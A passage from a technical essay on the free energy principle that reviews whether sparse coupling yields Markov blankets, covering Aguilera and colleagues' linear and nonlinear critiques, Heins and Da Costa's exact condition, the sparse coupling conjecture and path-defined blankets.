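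Da Costa's comment with Heins concerns the earlier step, from sparse coupling to a blanket. He comes closest to answering the point about average flows in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, which he and his co-authors posted in June 2021, a month after the critics' preprint, which they cite. They allow that a system's average free energy can rise for a while, but argue that the expected internal state minimises free energy for each blanket state. This is a claim about where μ̄ lies, so it doesn't require the two rates to be equal. It also answers Observation 5 wherever the function from μ̄ to η̄ exists, since the belief is then exactly right and the gap is zero. It doesn't address the critics' other point, that μ̄ can be determined from the blanket without using the internal states.

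## The comment on Aguilera and colleagues: when sparse coupling gives a Markov blanket

Biehl and colleagues had shown that the assumptions behind the free energy principle can fail. Aguilera and colleagues asked how often they hold. They studied linear systems in which every variable decays at rate 1 and the influences between variables are weak:

J = −I + C

Here I is the identity matrix and C contains the coupling strengths. Every variable receives noise of the same strength, Γ = ς²I. To see which couplings matter when C is small, one can write H and Q as a series of ever smaller terms (first C, then products of two couplings, and so on). Aguilera and colleagues argued that if the assumptions fail in such simple systems, they are unlikely to hold in more complicated ones.

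### How weak coupling breaks the blanket

They trace the expectation of a blanket to Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of arrows without loops. In such a diagram, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. But an organism and its surroundings influence each other in loops, where this rule can fail.

To first order in C, the blanket survives. The Hessian entry for external and internal states depends only on the direct coupling between them, which is zero. To second order it becomes

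H_ημ = −(1/4ς²)(C_ηs C_μsᵀ + C_ηa C_μaᵀ)

Each product multiplies a blanket state's influence on the external states by its influence on the internal states. The remaining dependence between internal and external states comes from past values of the blanket states, as in the critics' sparsely coupled system.

With all four couplings at 0.1 and ς = 1, the entry is −0.005. Given the blanket states, internal and external states then have a correlation of about 0.005. I estimate that it would take around 160,000 independent observations for a correlation that small to be two standard errors from zero. Doubling the couplings quadruples the correlation. The blanket is no longer exact, but it is still a good approximation, which Aguilera and colleagues accept when coupling is very weak.

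An exact blanket requires a special arrangement of influences. With one variable in each group, sparse coupling allows eight influences between groups, and a blanket requires their strengths to satisfy one further equation. Random strengths satisfy it with probability zero. The second-order term vanishes in a one-way loop because each blanket state drives only one side. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger coupling to destroy the loop's blanket in general, but the ring used earlier, with every influence at ½, keeps an exact blanket because its influences are all equal.

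### Why the simplified flow needs symmetry

Aguilera and colleagues also examined the assumption that no solenoidal flow circulates between groups. To first order,

Q_ηa = (ς²/2) C_ηa
Q_sμ = −(ς²/2) C_μsᵀ
Q_ηs = (ς²/2)(C_ηs − C_sηᵀ)

Setting the first two to zero leaves the chain η – s – a – μ described earlier. Setting the third to zero makes neighbouring groups, such as external and sensory states, influence each other equally, so circulation remains only within each group. Living things depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings, and Aguilera and colleagues give the example of cell membranes, whose inner and outer faces differ.

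The milder restriction that Friston, Da Costa and Parr proposed allows more asymmetry, but not much more. In the weakly coupled case with one variable per group, the present author finds that the direct influence of active on external states must then be

C_ηa = −½ C_sa (C_ηs − C_sη)

to second order. If C_sa and C_ηs are 0.1 and C_sη is zero, the system can act directly on its surroundings only with strength −0.005. A similar equation fixes the direct influence of sensory on internal states, and sensory and active states must still influence each other equally. That makes three constraints on eight couplings, so Aguilera's description of the suitable systems as a very narrow class applies to the milder restriction too.

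### The exact condition in Heins and Da Costa's comment

Heins and Da Costa don't dispute these calculations. They write that they are in "general agreement" with the critics that direct influence has no straightforward relationship to Markov blankets. They aim to find out exactly when a blanket appears.

For linear systems they succeed. If internal states have no direct influence on external ones, there is a blanket exactly when

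Q_ηs H_sμ + Q_ηa H_aμ + Q_ημ H_μμ = 0

The condition gives the right answer for both of the problematic systems discussed earlier (the calculations are the present author's). In the critics' sparsely coupled system, which has no blanket, the terms sum to −36/255, or about −0.14. In the one-way ring, the terms are 1/16, −1/16 and 0, which sum to zero. The condition therefore identifies a blanket that the restriction on Q would have missed. Like that restriction, though, it cannot be used for prediction, because checking it requires H.

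Heins and Da Costa then apply the restriction on Q, which shortens the condition to Q_ηs H_sμ = 0. This condition always holds, because the proof given earlier shows that sparse coupling and the restriction together make H_sμ zero. Heins and Da Costa therefore conceded more than they had to by treating it as something a system must still satisfy.

The exchange was friendly. Aguilera and colleagues thank Da Costa, Friston and Parr for feedback on their manuscript, and Heins and Da Costa thank Aguilera for finding a technical error in an earlier version of the comment. According to the contribution statement, Heins did the formal analysis and wrote the first draft, while Da Costa helped conceive the work and reviewed and edited the text.

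### The sparse coupling conjecture

The comment also takes up a bolder claim, the sparse coupling conjecture, which Friston, Heins, Da Costa and two colleagues had put forward in a 2021 paper on stochastic chaos. For any two states u and v,

J_uv J_vu = 0 ⟹ H_uv = 0

The left side is zero if the influence is missing in just one direction. Under the conjecture, two states with only a one-way influence between them are therefore still independent, given all the others. Its proponents expect this to hold "in a generic class of systems".

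Heins and Da Costa verify it for systems that obey the restriction on Q. In these systems, active states can influence external states with strength J_ηa = Q_ηs H_sa, external states don't influence active ones, and H_ηa is still zero. A system can therefore act on its surroundings without creating a dependence between its active states and external states.

The tilted two-variable example from the opening section falls outside that class and is a counterexample to the conjecture, because x₂ has no direct influence on x₁, yet H₁₂ = ½. The same problem arises in Aguilera's weakly coupled systems, where a one-way influence C_uv produces H_uv = −C_uv/(2ς²) to first order. For a coupling of 0.1 with ς = 1, that is −0.05, ten times the leak through the blanket. The generic class therefore can't include weakly coupled linear systems, however it is defined.

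In their "made simpler" paper, Friston and colleagues make the conjecture true by definition. They count coupling as sparse only if every term in the sum for J_uv is zero, and they set aside, as "edge cases", systems in which nonzero terms cancel. H_uv then has to be zero, since it appears in one of the terms. But in weakly coupled linear systems with all eight permitted influences, when J_μη is zero, it is usually because nonzero terms cancel, so the definition leaves out most of the systems that Aguilera and colleagues were asking about.

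### Circulation that depends on the state

Heins and Da Costa also work out the extra terms that the Jacobian gains when Q varies from state to state. For the influence of internal on sensory states they obtain, apart from second derivatives of Q,

J_sμ = (Q_ss − Γ_ss)H_sμ + ∇_μQ_sη · ∇_ηℑ + ∇_μQ_ss · ∇_sℑ

The last two terms measure how much internal states alter the circulation among sensory and external ones. In the bacterium, the cell's interior might change how strongly the membrane and the medium circulate with each other. The interior could then influence the membrane even when the two are conditionally independent.

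Heins and Da Costa therefore propose a locality condition, under which the solenoidal coupling between two states may depend only on those two states. The extra terms then vanish, and J_sμ is zero exactly when H_sμ is.

They assume the blanket between internal and external states before deriving this, but they could have proved that the blanket exists. Suppose Q has no entries linking autonomous states to the rest, and circulation among external and sensory states doesn't depend on internal states. Differentiating the flow of external and sensory states with respect to μ then acts only on ℑ, as it did when Q was constant, so the earlier proof still holds. This extension is the present author's. Friston and colleagues state nearly the same weaker condition in a footnote.

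Heins and Da Costa think locality may be natural in systems spread out in space, such as cells, neurons or groups of animals, where neighbours interact mainly with neighbours. They leave it to future work to check whether realistic models are local. Even if they are, locality alone doesn't guarantee a blanket, which depends mostly on certain entries of Q being zero. Aguilera's linear systems have a constant Q, which satisfies locality trivially, but they generally have no blanket.

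### Are blankets likely in large systems?

The exact condition is that a sum of products of entries from Q and H equals zero. In the comment's most ambitious argument, Heins and Da Costa argue that if both matrices become sparser as the number of variables grows, their nonzero entries will rarely be multiplied together, so the sum will usually be zero. They acknowledge that this depends on what one assumes about real systems.

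It depends above all on how the sparsity changes with size. Take two vectors of length 100, each with 3 nonzero entries in random places. The chance that they don't overlap is about 91%, and at length 1,000 it rises to 99%. But if 10% of the entries are nonzero, the chance is about 33% at length 100 and roughly 1 in 70,000 at length 1,000. The chance approaches certainty only if the number of nonzero entries grows more slowly than the square root of the length. (These calculations, and the rest under this heading, are the present author's own check.)

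Another difficulty is that a blanket needs the sum to vanish for every pair of one external and one internal variable. With ten of each, there are 100 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 91% chance, the sum would vanish for all 100 only about once in 10,000 tries. If the inside and the outside both grow in proportion to the whole system, the number of pairs rises faster than the chance of overlap falls. Exact blankets would then be less likely in larger randomly sparse systems, even with only 3 nonzero entries per vector.

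The arrangement of the entries could rescue the argument. If each variable's nonzero entries all belong to near neighbours, the entries for variables deep inside never overlap with those for variables far outside, whatever the size of the system. But short-range influences don't quite produce such matrices. The second-order term of Q is (ς²/4)(C² − (Cᵀ)²), where C² links variables two steps apart, and later terms link variables further apart. Each extra step multiplies the link by another factor of the coupling strength, so when coupling is weak, Q and H are nearly sparse. This supports an approximate blanket between distant states, which is reasonable to expect of a cell but weaker than the exact independence in the original argument.

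Da Costa also co-wrote *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which restates the conjecture for large systems, cites a proof that blankets appear with probability one in the large-system limit, and treats Aguilera's result as one about small systems. The strength of such a result depends on its assumption about how sparsity scales. Researchers are still testing whether short-range forces generically produce blankets. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) tests this computationally on spots that copy themselves in a model of a chemical reaction.

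### Two tests out of equilibrium

In his comment on the target paper, Friston had dismissed the linear results, arguing that linear dynamics describe living systems poorly. Heins then joined Aguilera and two others to study nonlinear systems. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López et al., 2022), they measured conditional mutual information, which is how much information the internal states still give about the external ones once the blanket states are known. It is zero only if the blanket is exact.

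Their first system joins two copies of the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos with three variables. One variable from each copy belongs to the blanket. The other two variables in one copy are internal, and those in the other are external. The 2021 paper on stochastic chaos had found a blanket here, but only after replacing the true steady-state density with a Gaussian. Aguilera and colleagues ran 10 million trajectories from random starting points, sorted them into a histogram with 25 bins for each of the six variables, and found no blanket in the coupled system. The histogram has about 244 million cells, far more than there were trajectories, and such sparse data can create spurious dependence. As a control, they analysed two uncoupled Lorenz systems in the same way and found dependence near zero, which eases this worry.

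The other system is a kinetic Ising model, a network of units called spins that take the value +1 or −1 and influence one another's next value. Six spins have only 64 possible states, so the team could calculate the probabilities exactly. They tried 10,000 sets of couplings over a range of temperatures. The blanket was exact when the couplings were symmetric and the system was therefore in equilibrium. It failed when the couplings were random and asymmetric, and the failure grew with the system's distance from equilibrium. The team measured that distance by entropy production, which reflects how different a film of the system would look in reverse. The failure was especially large near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

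This is awkward for a theory of living things, which stay far from equilibrium. It doesn't settle the argument about size, because both systems have only six variables. The paper calls the idea that high dimensionality might guarantee blankets "a speculation" and cites Heins and Da Costa's comment as one source of the idea. Heins co-wrote both the comment and the paper.

Aguilera and colleagues answered the comments the following March, in *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023). They say their critique addresses one of several technical theories developed within the free energy programme. Besides the technical review, they think its main contribution is to show the value of basing criticism on specific models.

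### A boundary defined over whole paths

Other defenders changed the definition of the boundary. Before Sakthivadivel proposed the move to paths in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and five co-authors had already worked out the corresponding independence in the "made simpler" paper. Write b[τ] for everything the blanket states do from time 0 to time τ, and x₀ for the state of the whole system at the start. Then

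p(μ[τ], η[τ] | b[τ], x₀) = p(μ[τ] | b[τ], x₀) p(η[τ] | b[τ], x₀)

Sparse coupling alone gives a Markov blanket over paths, without a steady state or any restriction on Q. The probability of a path depends on how far each variable's motion departs from its flow. External and sensory flows involve η but not μ, and active and internal flows involve μ but not η. No term contains both, so the probability splits into two factors. The critics' sparsely coupled system has no blanket in its steady-state density, but it has an exact one over paths because the blanket's full history contains information that its present value lacks.

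Friston and colleagues also give a less sound derivation based on entropy. It equates the uncertainty about an external path, given the blanket path, with the noise in the external states. But external states drive sensory ones, so the sensory path reveals part of that noise. The argument from the form of the flow doesn't have this problem.

Later work has built on the path version. Friston, Da Costa and others developed it in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which compares the free energy principle with a theory of consciousness, also conditions on blanket paths. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, use the path version to find objects in data. Their algorithm labels each small element as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its environment.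 Because the labels can change over time, the algorithm can follow an object that moves or exchanges matter. They tried it on Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell. They agree with critics of the steady-state version, writing that such a blanket is "rarely realized, even in systems that have actual blanket structure".

However, their general equations omit the requirement that no boundary variable respond to both the inside and the outside. Suppose a boundary variable moves at the rate η + μ plus noise. Anyone who knows its path then knows roughly the sum of η and μ, so learning one reveals something about the other, and the two are not independent given that path. Dividing the boundary into sensory and active states prevents this, because neither kind responds to both sides.

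The path version works as a reply about whether a boundary exists. It even allows the one-way loop from world to senses to interior to action, which the restriction on Q excludes. But it changes the claim. The original claim was that missing influences also produce an independence visible in a snapshot of the system. Over paths, the independence is almost a restatement of the missing influences, and an observer needs the whole history of the blanket to see it.

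The old account of inference also doesn't follow from the new boundary. After establishing independence over paths, Friston and colleagues define the belief q(η) as the distribution of external states given the *present* sensory states, and equate it with the distribution given the sensory, active and internal states together. That equality requires independence in the steady-state density, which the path argument doesn't prove. A belief that matched the new boundary would depend on the blanket's history, and the free energy lemma would need a new derivation for such beliefs.
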